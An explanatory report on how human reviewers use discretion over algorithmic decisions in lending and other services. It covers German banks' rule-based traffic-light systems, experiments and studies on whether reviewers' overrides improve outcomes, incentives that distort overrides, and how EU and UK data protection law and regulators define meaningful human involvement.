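# Human discretion over algorithmic decisions and the incentives that distort it

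## How a person comes to decide alongside an algorithm

Banks, insurers, employers and public bodies use algorithms to help decide whether a person gets a loan, a policy, a job or a benefit. An algorithm here can be a list of fixed if-then rules, a scorecard that adds up points, a machine-learning model fitted to past cases, or a language model that processes ordinary text. Its output is the score, classification or recommendation it returns for one case. In many organisations an employee, called the reviewer, sees the output and can confirm or change the decision. Discretion is the reviewer's authority to decide a case differently from the output for reasons found in that case, and an override is a decision that departs from the output. An override is favourable if it helps the affected person, for example by granting a loan despite a poor score, and adverse if it hurts them.

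Lawyers and engineers usually speak of a "human in the loop", which the law review article *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". Someone who oversees the whole process without deciding each case is "on" the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds the human "in command", who determines at a high level what the system does. Human involvement means that a person helps make a decision before it takes effect, while human intervention means that a person reviews an automated decision afterwards, usually because the affected person asked for it.

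### A loan application in Germany

A team led from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin did its first case study on consumer lending. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes how German banks handle consumer loans of up to about one million euros, a common threshold above which more people take part.

The applicant fills in a form, online or at a branch. The bank derives an internal rating from its own records of the applicant's income, spending and account history. It also obtains an outside credit score, in Germany usually from the credit agency Schufa. This score reflects such things as missed payments and the number of credit cards and current loans. The bank's software combines all this into a recommendation, which it displays as a traffic light. Green means the front-desk adviser, who deals with the applicant, should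 generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. Yellow means the rules give no clear answer, so the adviser brings in a risk analyst, a specialist in judging whether borrowers will repay, to review the application individually.

The bank's management sets the software's rules and its IT staff implement them. According to interviewees, the bank's own assessment uses no machine learning. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an English summary of the project, likewise describes rigid if-then systems and says that adaptive AI is not yet widely used for this purpose. The study's findings about reviewers therefore concern people working with rule-based software. Somebody in the bank can in principle identify which condition produced a red light. That is much harder with a machine-learning model, and reviewers may well treat its output differently.

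Advisers have much less discretion than analysts, according to the project's German practice report, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025). When the light is green or red, the adviser has in effect no room to decide. When it is yellow, the adviser may send the analyst a non-binding recommendation. The software shows the credit score and other data behind the light only if the adviser looks them up, which is unusual. The analyst receives the rating along with all the other information available to the bank, may disregard the rating, and makes the final decision. Analysts typically decide one or two cases a day, which leaves time to check whether the information is plausible. But some interviewees thought that regulation narrows analysts' discretion, and one saw a growing tendency among supervisors to prefer automated processes.

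An employee decides only the yellow cases, although an expert in credit risk told the researchers that a person decides whatever the rating. In the green and red cases, an employee is present, but management decided the outcome when it set the rules.

An adviser who notices something unusual about a red case can still take it to a higher level or, in exceptional cases, start a manual process outside the software. A customer can also ask for a second look. These are all forms of referral, in which a case passes from the algorithm to a reviewer because it is uncertain, unusual or disputed, though only uncertain cases are referred automatically.

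This picture rests on what people in Germany told Züger and colleagues, who followed desk research with a roundtable of 13 experts and then 13 interviews with 19 people. (The practice report mentions a second roundtable at the end of the project.) Ten of the interviewees worked for lending institutions, and nine came from elsewhere, including debt counselling, consumer advice, research and Schufa. At least six of the 19 worked at just two banks, Commerzbank and HypoVereinsbank, according to the practice report's list of interviewees. The report acknowledges that it covers a small part of a complex reality and that practice elsewhere in the industry may differ. It gives no counts of overrides and no default rates, so the study can show how discretion works and what people in the trade think of it, but not how often reviewers use it or whether their decisions turn out better than the rules'.

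### The severance case

One interviewee, who advises business customers at HypoVereinsbank, described a couple he had recently dealt with. The man had accepted a severance offer because he was close to retirement. His pension would start in exactly ten months, and the severance pay was enough to support the couple until then. The adviser said no existing rating system could account for such a case. The data fields show that the man has no income, so the loan is rejected. Staff can overrule the rejection, but someone has to look at the couple's situation first. Züger and colleagues do not report whether the couple got the loan.

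The starting date of the man's pension is an example of soft information, meaning facts about a case that the algorithm's data fields do not hold. The name is a little misleading, since a letter from the pension office is as reliable a document as a payslip. Its content is called "soft" because the form has no box for it.

The case is therefore weaker evidence about the limits of machines than the adviser took it to be. He said that an AI cannot at present judge such a situation, but the systems the study describes were not AI in the sense he seems to have meant, and elsewhere in the practice report he is unsure what kind of system his bank uses. A bank could add fields for severance pay and future pensions so that its rules could deal with this couple, but it could not do so for every circumstance in advance. The same adviser recalled parents on parental leave who he had thought could not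 get a mortgage, until a colleague in processing found their situation understandable and told him to do everything by hand. The practice report also mentions applicants with a job certain to start later. Each of these gaps is easy to close once someone has noticed it, but there will be others.

How the couple reaches a reviewer also matters. If the rules always reject a case like theirs, as the adviser said, the light is red rather than yellow, and the system does not automatically refer them to an analyst. They get a review only if an adviser notices the problem or they know they can ask for one. Someone who applies through a website may have no one to notice and may not know to ask, and the adviser complained that online forms often lack even a free-text field for an explanation.

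Knowing an applicant's circumstances doesn't settle the decision either. A careful reviewer would check that the severance pay covers both living costs and loan instalments for ten months, and that the pension can then cover the instalments for the rest of the loan. The adviser's account, as published, covers only the first ten months. Suppose another applicant still earns a good salary but will retire in ten months on a small pension. The rules give a green light because the current income is healthy. Here the same kind of soft information supports an adverse override rather than a favourable one.

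### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who want a human in the loop rarely say what that person should do, so no one can tell whether the person is doing it. They list nine roles for that person, which overlap in practice.

- *Corrective*: the person improves the decision, by catching plain errors, by countering bias, or by fitting a generally sound output to an individual's circumstances, which they call situational correction.
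- *Resilience*: the person takes over, or stops the system, when it fails.
- *Justificatory*: the person gives reasons that the affected person can accept or contest.
- *Dignitary*: the person's presence keeps the affected person from being a mere object of processing.
- *Accountability*: somebody bears the responsibility.
- *Stand-in*: the person's presence is proof that someone has done something about the worries over automation.
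- *Friction*: the person slows things down, on purpose.
- *"Warm body"*: the arrangement protects the person's job.
- *Interface*: the person helps others to use the system.

Situational correction is closest to the severance case. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a tool that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, and a patient who will not accept one because of their faith as a Jehovah's Witness. The estimate may be right for most patients but wrong for this one. They also recognize that tailoring can go too far. Every case differs from every other in some way, and a reviewer who tailors by default gives up the fairness of treating like cases alike and much of the algorithm's efficiency and accuracy.

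Züger and colleagues propose two changes to this list. They want the resilience role to include the yellow light, since nothing has broken down when the software hands an uncertain case to an analyst. They also add "special case handling", which is the ability and the mandate to recognise that a case lies beyond what the system can process and to handle it some other way. This role overlaps heavily with situational correction, and the severance case fits either label, but the proposal usefully adds the mandate. The colleague who told the adviser to process the parents' mortgage by hand bypassed the software rather than adjusting its output, and her bank allowed her to do so.

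Assigning a person a role in a decision does not ensure that anyone performs it. Crootof and colleagues warn against assuming that a human and a machine working together will combine the human's flexibility with the machine's consistency. The human may instead show automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. Reviewers may also rubber-stamp outputs, confirming them routinely without an assessment that could change them, whether out of trust, for lack of time, or because nobody expects anything else. Michigan's unemployment agency ran an automated system that accused benefit claimants of fraud. A later audit found that 93 percent of the accusations the system made on its own were wrong, as were 44 percent of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. The two figures come from different sets of cases, so the difference does not measure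 the reviewers' effect, but 44 percent is still a very poor result for accusations that a person had looked at.

Serving as the accountable person can also harm the reviewer. Crootof and colleagues adopt the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system's failure and so protects the system and those who designed or bought it. This can happen even to an employee who has no real power over the outcome.

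### What else moves a reviewer

Züger and colleagues looked for factors that influence the reviewers' decisions without determining them, unlike income or repayment history. Some concern the bank and its environment: the shortage of skilled staff, the perceived need to automate, the law, and the bank's economic orientation and organisation. Seven concern the reviewers themselves: personal contact with applicants (for advisers), the amount of latitude (for analysts), understanding of the scoring system, incentives, the bank's attitude to errors, the routine that comes with experience, and how reviewers see their profession. Another seven concern the technology: the quality and choice of data, the transparency of the system and the design of its screens, supervision of the system, its architecture (rules or statistics), its provisions for special cases, the complexity of the decision, and what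 happens to the system's mistakes once someone finds them. The list comes from interviews and has no weights, so it can't be used to decide which factor to fix first.

Many of these factors affect how well a reviewer can judge. A better screen shows the analyst more of the case, and an adviser who knows that the software only applies rules has a better idea of what it will miss. Incentives, by contrast, can give the reviewer a reason to prefer one answer before opening the file. A bank that rewards accurate forecasts may get cautious reviewers, and one that rewards the total volume of loans may get bold ones. The practice report adds targets for the number of customers, which come close to a retention incentive, meaning any reward, target or pressure that makes a reviewer favour keeping a customer. Züger and colleagues present these effects as possibilities and describe no loan that a bonus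 changed. Testing whether pay distorts decisions would take lending records and experiments.

Fear of blame has the opposite effect. A reviewer who expects serious consequences for a single wrong decision may be less willing to override the output, because the reviewer would clearly be responsible if the loan then failed. According to the practice report, an asymmetry makes this worse, as a bank can check for defaults only among the loans it granted. If it wrongly turns down the couple with the severance pay, no default will reveal the mistake, so nobody will be held responsible for it.

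Reviewers also act on their own convictions. The adviser who described the severance case said that colleagues in the credit department turn down a sound customer because the bank once had a default in the same line of business. A finance researcher heard a bank's representative say at a conference that the bank will refuse even a consumer loan when everything looks good but the employee has a bad gut feeling. Personal judgement can also serve the customer against the bank's interest. A debt counsellor remembered a client whose bank adviser broke the rules by telling them that they could no longer manage and should find out how to file for insolvency.

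These are anecdotes, the last two second-hand, and the part about sectors probably concerns a firm rather than a household. Still, they show why discretion is hard to govern. The authority that lets a reviewer count a pension ten months away also lets the reviewer act on an old default in someone else's company, a sales target, or the wish to stay out of trouble, and the reason may not be clear from the file. A reviewer could accurately write "special circumstances" about the man with the severance pay, but might also write it about a customer whom the branch does not want to lose. A bank that abolished overrides would prevent those made for bad reasons, but it would also go back to treating the couple as having no income.

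## Choosing which cases a person should decide

A bank can give reviewers discretion in some cases and let the algorithm decide the rest. It can have a person review every case, refer only the cases in which the algorithm is uncertain, open an exception route for applicants whose circumstances don't fit the data fields, or give each reviewer a fixed number of overrides to use on any case. Banks can also combine these arrangements. For example, the German banks that refer yellow cases to an analyst also occasionally allow a manual process for a red one.

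### Four arrangements

A small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang has a person review every case. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how its loan officers decided alone until 2020 and a machine-learning system decided alone from 2021, until the company brought people back in mid-2023. A regulator had capped its interest rates at 24 percent, so it could no longer offset high risks by charging more, and competition was pushing it towards businesses for which soft information presumably matters more. The current system uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, and draws on more than 20,000 variables. It recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who prepared the file, makes the decision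 and records the reasons.

With this arrangement nobody has to predict where the algorithm will fail. The man with the severance pay would meet a reviewer even if he didn't know he could ask for one. So would the applicant with a good salary and a small pension ahead, whom the rules wrongly favour and who has no reason to complain. But half an hour per applicant is expensive, and much of what the reviewers add may be routine. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examines loans to companies, where a scorecard gives each company a preliminary risk rating and a manager then sets the final one, sometimes several notches away. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, could predict the manager's final rating with more than 95 percent accuracy. This suggests that the bank could have written much of the managers' reasoning into the scorecard and kept the managers for qualitative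 judgements, such as how well a company is run. It doesn't prove that the managers simply accepted the scorecard's ratings, because the prediction also drew on financial figures and on those qualitative judgements.

Even if a person reviews every case, their judgment isn't an independent second opinion if they see the algorithm's output first. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies bail judges, who set the terms of defendants' release before trial. The judges received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent.

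Referring only the uncertain cases takes far less work. A scorecard or machine-learning model can do what the yellow light does for the German banks' rules by referring everyone whose score falls near the cut-off. This works to the extent that the uncertain cases are also the ones the algorithm gets wrong. It does not help the couple with the severance pay, whose rejection looked clear. A person also won't necessarily do better on a borderline case. Some applicants are near the cut-off because their chances of repaying are about even, and a conversation with a reviewer won't change that.

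An exception route sends a case to review because of a missing fact, not its score. An adviser or the applicant reports something relevant that the form has no field for, and a reviewer who may set the output aside examines the evidence. Of the four arrangements, this one fits soft information best, and it keeps the number of reviews small. But it favours applicants who have an attentive adviser or argue well. It also corrects only errors that hurt the applicant, because nobody with a green light asks for an exception. To tell exceptions from favours, the bank has to require the reviewer to name the missing fact and attach the document that proves it.

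The fourth arrangement, a budget of overrides, so far exists mainly as theory. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker who assigns scarce housing places. In each period, one place is available for two households. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off, and the caseworker can override the rule to give it to the household that would benefit more. The caseworker has a limited number of overrides to use across all periods. The best policy is to override only when the gain exceeds a threshold equal to the value of saving the override for later. With τ periods and k overrides left, the threshold is V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1), where V is the expected total welfare over the remaining periods.

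Suppose a reviewer has one override left and two cases to go. In half of all cases an override would gain nothing, and in the other half it would gain between €500 and €700, or €600 on average. Saving the override for the last case is then worth €300 on average, so the reviewer should use it on the first case if it would gain anything there. Now suppose that nine in ten of the useful overrides gain only €100 and the tenth gains €5,100. The average is still €600 and saving the override is still worth €300, but the reviewer should now pass over a €100 case and save the override in case the last one gains €5,100. Multiplying every amount by ten would change neither answer. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that how often an ideal reviewer overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size.

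A budget for overrides makes reviewers rank their cases and limits the damage a careless one can do. But it restricts the best reviewer as tightly as the worst, and it depends on reviewers being able to estimate the gain from an override, which is the hard part of the job. It is also unfair even when the reviewer's judgement is ideal. The threshold for an override changes with the time and the overrides remaining, so the reviewer will treat two people with identical circumstances differently if one applies early in the period and the other late. If four couples with severance pay apply in a month when the adviser has three overrides left, at least one couple's case will be decided by the rule.

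Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, rather than testing a budget on real reviewers. Caseworkers in those years relied on their own judgement, without a scoring tool, so the researchers reconstructed a default rule by fitting a small decision tree to the placements and counted departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers were less likely to move a household down from transitional housing to an emergency shelter when places in transitional housing had recently come free. The odds fell by 19 percent for a typical rise in such vacancies (one standard deviation). The odds of an override were also 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, although harder cases left over from the weekend could explain that. So even without a formal budget, a household's chance of an exception varied with how full the housing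 was.

### What the reviewer can add

All four arrangements assume that a reviewer can improve on the algorithm's output. The best test of this comes from trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods to another business and lets it pay later. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with Credit2B, a company that scores these buyers with a neural network and recommends a credit limit for each. They randomly gave half of 428 suppliers an on-screen slider that let staff raise or lower the recommended limit "to incorporate your expertise and private information". Economists use "private information" to mean what a lender has learned about a borrower that others cannot look up, which includes much of what this report calls soft information.

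Suppliers without the slider still had some discretion, since actual lending differed from the recommended limit by 62 percent on average across the sample. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less. But many suppliers needed a credit report in the file before they could approve a loan. The slider changed the figure in that report, so lending a different amount from the recommended limit no longer conflicted with the paperwork.

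Suppliers who got the slider at the end of November 2018 increased their departures from the recommendation by 18 percent more than the control group did. They did not lend more in total, but made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, which suggests that staff mainly used the slider to back buyers whom the neural network had rated too low. Over the next two months, the share of credit that went from current to overdue fell by 13 percent more than in the control group.

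Nearly all of this improvement came from private firms without an account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For listed firms, and for private firms with such an account, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. This fits the idea that discretion helps where a person can find out things that are not in the algorithm's data sources. The suppliers also adjusted the limits of new customers more than those of old ones. Costello and colleagues had expected the reverse, because lenders learn about a borrower over time. Suppliers said they investigate new customers thoroughly, whereas the neural network has few past transactions to work with.

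The experiment has limits. Two months is a short time to judge credit, the researchers did not register their subgroups in advance, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The borrowers were businesses, and a supplier who sells to a firm every week learns things about it that a bank clerk seldom learns about a consumer.

Chen and colleagues also examined soft information, this time in actual loans at the Chinese lender. They took 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 and compared the profit on each with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the machine-learning system. The officers' loans earned 13,153 yuan on average, against an estimated 12,109 under the system, a gain of about 9 percent. The system had recommended refusing about 61 percent of these loans. For those, the researchers make the bold assumption that the company would have lent the money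 to other borrowers at its average rate, with the same repayment record. If the borrowers the system prefers repay better, the method understates what the system would have earned and overstates the officers' advantage. Few loans lost principal, which limits the possible error.

In some of their written reasons, officers cited soft information, such as relatives who would help to repay, the explanation for a lawsuit or an unusual movement of cash, the prospects of the business, or a recommendation from an existing client. Officers added more profit on loans with such notes than on others, but the differences were small, between 3.5 and 7.5 percent of a standard deviation.

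Human review may also help in consumer lending. In *Second Opinions*, presented in 2026, Woo, Kim and Ryu use data from 2007 to 2020 on LendingClub, a large American peer-to-peer lending platform. An algorithm priced each loan, and a person then verified some borrowers' applications. Among borrowers with identical visible credit profiles, the researchers found that those who were verified paid higher interest rates. The increases helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's own prediction. Woo and colleagues conclude that the reviewers drew better inferences from the same information, and perhaps added a margin for caution.

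That conclusion depends on borrowers having been chosen for verification at random. LendingClub's *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source* suggests otherwise. According to the company, its statistical models "occasionally identify applications that need additional confirmation", and it also runs random checks "at times". It has verified income or its source on 69.6 percent of the loans issued since 2008. Matching borrowers on their visible profiles removes only the differences recorded in the data. If the models picked out applications for some other reason, part of the reviewers' apparent insight may come from the models' selection. Verification can also mean asking for payslips or tax forms, so the reviewers may have had more information. In that case, a bank could benefit from asking for these documents even if its reviewers had no special skill.

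### Skill

The average can hide large differences between reviewers. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, *Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) studied bail judges in an American city who could override a predictive algorithm's recommendation. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random ones. The other 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These better judges seem to have used relevant private information more often and reacted less strongly to highly salient events. Having more information can also make a judge's decisions worse, for example when the judge gives too much weight to an alarming detail in a file.

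This suggests a fifth way to allocate discretion, by reviewer instead of by case. An organisation could give wide authority to reviewers whose past overrides have mostly been right and ask the others to get a colleague's agreement. That would require a long record for each reviewer, since a few people will look good over a short one by luck alone.

Chen and colleagues saw similar variation across loans. The officer's changes lowered the estimated profit on about 43 percent of them, and the worst changes lost far more than the best ones gained. Officers did particularly badly compared with the system when the borrower already had loans from other institutions. Their contribution on those loans was lower by 23.8 percent of a standard deviation, a far bigger effect than any found for soft information. Chen and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm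 even when it performs better, and quote an experienced officer who said "we have better judgement than the model". But the results would be the same if officers respected the system and were bad at assessing several overlapping debts. Chen and colleagues point to a similar result in car lending, where Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that machine underwriters outperformed human ones, partly because the humans handled complex cases less well.

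This matters for referral because a bank would naturally send cases that look complex to a person, and those may be the cases its reviewers are least suited to decide. A borrower with five loans is complex, but all five may be in the data, and a machine-learning model can weigh them more consistently than a tired officer can. A young firm with no public accounts may be a simple case, but one with almost no data. The evidence from trade credit and from the Chinese lender favours referring the young firm.

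The opposite could be true of rule-based software. The German banks' if-then rules cover only what they were written to cover, so they may mishandle a case with an unusual combination of ordinary facts, even when the form includes every fact. A reviewer can add more alongside such rules than alongside a neural network.

### Better for whom

These studies also disagree because they measure success differently, and a decision can be good by one measure and bad by another. Angelova and colleagues look at accuracy and fairness, Woo and colleagues at default, and Chen and colleagues at the lender's profit.

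The Chinese officers lent more than the system recommended, at lower rates and for longer. On average they approved 161,846 yuan at 14.51 percent for about 25 months, where the system had recommended 126,947 yuan at 18.15 percent for about 17 months. The larger amounts account for most of the variation in the officers' contribution to profit. A lower rate clearly helps the borrower, but a larger debt may either help or lead to trouble. Profit is a poor guide to which, because the company usually gets its money back and may lose little on a loan that badly harms the borrower. Chen and colleagues report that collectors first call and then visit. If that fails, they may contact relatives, acquaintances and business associates to shame the borrower into paying, and after that the company sues.

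In the trade credit experiment, discretion made late payment worse among buyers that several suppliers were competing for. But total orders grew by 68 percent more at suppliers with the slider than at the others. Costello and colleagues could not break orders down by buyer, so it is a guess, though a plausible one, that staff knowingly took more risk to win sales. The neural network predicted only whether a buyer would pay on time, and by that standard these overrides were mistakes, even if they increased sales.

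Human review made loans more expensive for LendingClub's borrowers. If the reviewers judged the risk correctly, the higher prices were more accurate and investors gained, but borrowers would have preferred the lower prices. The housing model of Pokharel and colleagues has a similar conflict, because each override raises total welfare at the expense of the worse-off household. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the service is for, so measuring the caseworkers' accuracy can't settle the question.

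A person's involvement can change the result without improving the decision. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a study with one of Germany's largest savings banks. A machine-learning model produced advice on investing in personal loans. Bankers saw this advice and had the final say over what to recommend. They changed the kind of advice but left its average quality about the same. The researchers then approached customers in a branch and gave them money to invest. Each customer made a first choice, received advice and chose again. Some received the model's advice, some the joint advice of a banker and the model, and some this joint advice labelled as human advice.

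Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the model's, especially for riskier investments, and ended up better off. They followed it just as closely when they believed that a banker had worked alone, so they probably didn't expect the combination to produce better advice. In a further online experiment, emotional trust in the adviser appeared to explain the effect. Because the benefit comes from persuasion, it lasts only as long as the advice is good. Customers who trust a banker's poor recommendation more than a machine's will lose more money by following it. The experiment also differs from lending in that customers were free to ignore the advice, while a loan applicant is bound by a refusal.

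### A worked example

Whether human review is worthwhile depends on its accuracy, the stakes and the time it takes, as an example with invented numbers shows. An algorithm refers 1,000 cases to a reviewer, who overrides 120 of them, correcting 70 errors and introducing 50 new ones. If all errors are equally serious, the review avoids 20 on balance. At 12 minutes a case, it takes 200 hours, or ten hours for each error avoided. If the reviewer's time costs €50 an hour, the review is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than €500.

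Errors are rarely equally serious. If a right override brings a benefit b and a wrong one does harm c, the net benefit of the 120 overrides is 70b − 50c, which is zero when the harm is 1.4 times the benefit. An override makes sense only if its chance of being right is greater than c / (b + c). If b and c are equal, that threshold is 50 percent, and this reviewer exceeds it by being right 58 percent of the time. If a wrong override does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the reviewer must be right more than 83 percent of the time.

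Suppose now that all 120 overrides are favourable, meaning that the reviewer grants loans the algorithm would have refused. An override is right if the borrower repays and wrong if the borrower defaults. The table shows what the same 120 decisions are worth to two lenders and their borrowers. The first lender loses much of its money when a borrower defaults and does not pursue the borrower afterwards. The second recovers nearly all its money through harsh collection.

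| Whose result | Gain per repaid loan | Loss per default | 70 repaid, 50 in default |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | €1,000 | €5,000 | −€180,000 |
| Its borrowers | €4,000 | €3,000 | +€130,000 |
| Second lender | €1,000 | €500 | +€45,000 |
| Its borrowers | €4,000 | €6,000 | −€20,000 |

The first lender would want to stop these overrides even though its borrowers gain from them as a group, while the second would want more of them even though its borrowers lose overall. Neither lender could tell from its own accounts how its borrowers fared. In both cases, the 50 people in default are worse off however much the other 70 gained, and the group totals don't show this.

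A single total can also obscure a difference between two kinds of override. Suppose instead that 60 of the 120 are favourable, with 45 right and 15 wrong, and 60 are adverse, with 25 right and 35 wrong. If all errors matter equally, the favourable overrides avoid 30 errors on balance and the adverse ones add 10. This reviewer is good at spotting people the algorithm underrates but poor at spotting those it overrates. The bank would do better to let the reviewer overrule the algorithm to approve loans but not to refuse them.

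The bank can use the same arithmetic to choose which cases a person reviews. The reviewer spends 176 of the 200 hours on the 880 cases that end in a confirmation. Suppose 100 of the 120 overrides, 65 right and 35 wrong, came from 300 cases that the bank could have recognised in advance, because the applicant had a thin credit record or had written something in the free-text field. Reviewing only those 300 would take 60 hours and avoid a net 30 errors, or one for every two hours of work. The other 700 cases take 140 hours and produce five right overrides and 15 wrong ones, so the bank should leave them to the algorithm, which would result in ten fewer errors. The bank can learn this only if it can tell afterwards which overrides were right, which is difficult for applicants it refused.

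## What the law counts as real human involvement

The law treats cases that a bank doesn't assign to a reviewer as automated decisions, and it may treat some of the reviewed ones that way too. Automated decisions carry extra duties, and in the EU they need a special justification. Courts and regulators have therefore had to work out how much a reviewer must do before a decision counts as made by a person.

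### The European rule

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented.

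The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid the rule by having an employee click to confirm each refusal. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed a related loophole in *Case C‑634/21*, known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from Schufa. Schufa told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

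The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the referring German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is too low. The judges reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation for a decision, Article 22 wouldn't apply to Schufa. The applicant then couldn't get an explanation from anyone, because the bank generally doesn't know how the score was calculated.

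The legal question is therefore how far the outcome depends on the score, even when a bank employee signs the refusal. The judges set no percentage for this ("almost all" describes the facts of the case). The rate of agreement alone can't show dependence, because a reviewer who studies every file and usually agrees with the score will produce much the same figures as one who studies none.

At the German banks in the study by Züger and colleagues, an analyst handling a yellow case is free to disregard the score, which counts as real human involvement. A refusal in a red case is very likely an automated decision, even with an adviser sitting opposite the customer, because the adviser can't disregard the score. For the couple with the severance pay, the automated decision would probably be the bank's own rather than Schufa's, since the software rejects the man for having no income, whatever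 his credit score.

### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply to decisions from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework based on safeguards. A British lender may now automate a refusal if it provides those safeguards, including human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

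Under Article 22A a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, explained how it reads these words in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) has five criteria (ADM stands for automated decision-making). The reviewer should:

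- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should meet these criteria each time they decide about a person. Spot checks are therefore not enough, because the unchecked decisions had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The ICO also wants a record of what the reviewer did.

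Human involvement comes before a decision is made, whereas human intervention comes after. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and an employee looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result. That decision is automated, however carefully the employee later reviews it. In another example, a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. But it is unclear from the example whether the manager asked the employee for a reason, which is how any soft information would have come to light.

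The draft is also unclear about rule-based software, the kind the German banks use. According to the ICO, software that merely applies a simple rule set by a person isn't making a decision, as when a shop's software rejects a type of payment card that the shop doesn't accept. A bank might argue that "no income, no loan" is such a rule and that management made the decision when it wrote the rule. The argument is weak, because the traffic light combines the applicant's income, account history and credit score, and so evaluates a person in a way that a card check does not. The bank would have a stronger argument if the software applied only a single hard rule on income. If the exemption covered that rule, the couple would lose the protection of Article 22A because the rule that rejects them is so crude.

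The draft guidance shows how the regulator interprets the law, but it is not binding. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the regulator planned to issue final guidance that summer, and a statutory code of practice is not expected to take effect until 2027. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts must take it into account.

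### Hiring managers who glance at the red candidates

Organisations can misjudge their own reviews, as the ICO found among employers. Its report *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Many used tools that score each candidate's suitability from written applications or skills tests. Recruiters weight the traits they want, such as adaptability. The regulator does not distinguish simple scorecards from machine learning.

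Most of these employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. The ICO concluded in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. Managers often seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

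A case study in that chapter uses the same three colours as the German banks' software. The manager has been trained to review every score, but reads the green candidates' answers first, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated. These candidates have the most to gain from a review and are the most likely to go without one. Because the same manager can make human decisions about some candidates in a batch and rubber-stamp others, an employer can't decide once for a whole process whether the human involvement is real.

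These findings come from voluntary conversations, not an audit, and the ICO's *Key findings* states that the work looked at organisational processes, not at what happened to candidates. They don't support an estimate of how many rejections in Britain are automated. The chapter also cites a survey of 1,000 British human resources and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks. Thirty-seven percent said they automated rejections entirely, which suggests they knew that no person was reviewing those decisions.

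The ICO says employers who fail the test can either give every candidate a meaningful review or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. The second option may give organisations less reason to use token reviewers in Britain than in the EU, where an organisation that qualifies for no exception needs a human in the process to make the decision lawful.

### Drivers and their accounts

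A company can fail the test even when it has employees review what its software flags, as a Dutch case about Uber drivers shows. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and said that employees in a risk team had examined the cases and made the decisions. Uber had to prove that this review was real, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that it had not shown the employees' part to be much more than symbolic. The company had not established how well qualified the employees were, and the drivers had had no chance to give their side.

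Three years later the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The French authority, the CNIL, had received the original complaint, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) sets out the finding. Uber's systems suspended drivers temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". According to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*, drivers could come under suspicion for taking detours that the system classed as unnecessary, or for accepting trips they apparently did not intend to complete.

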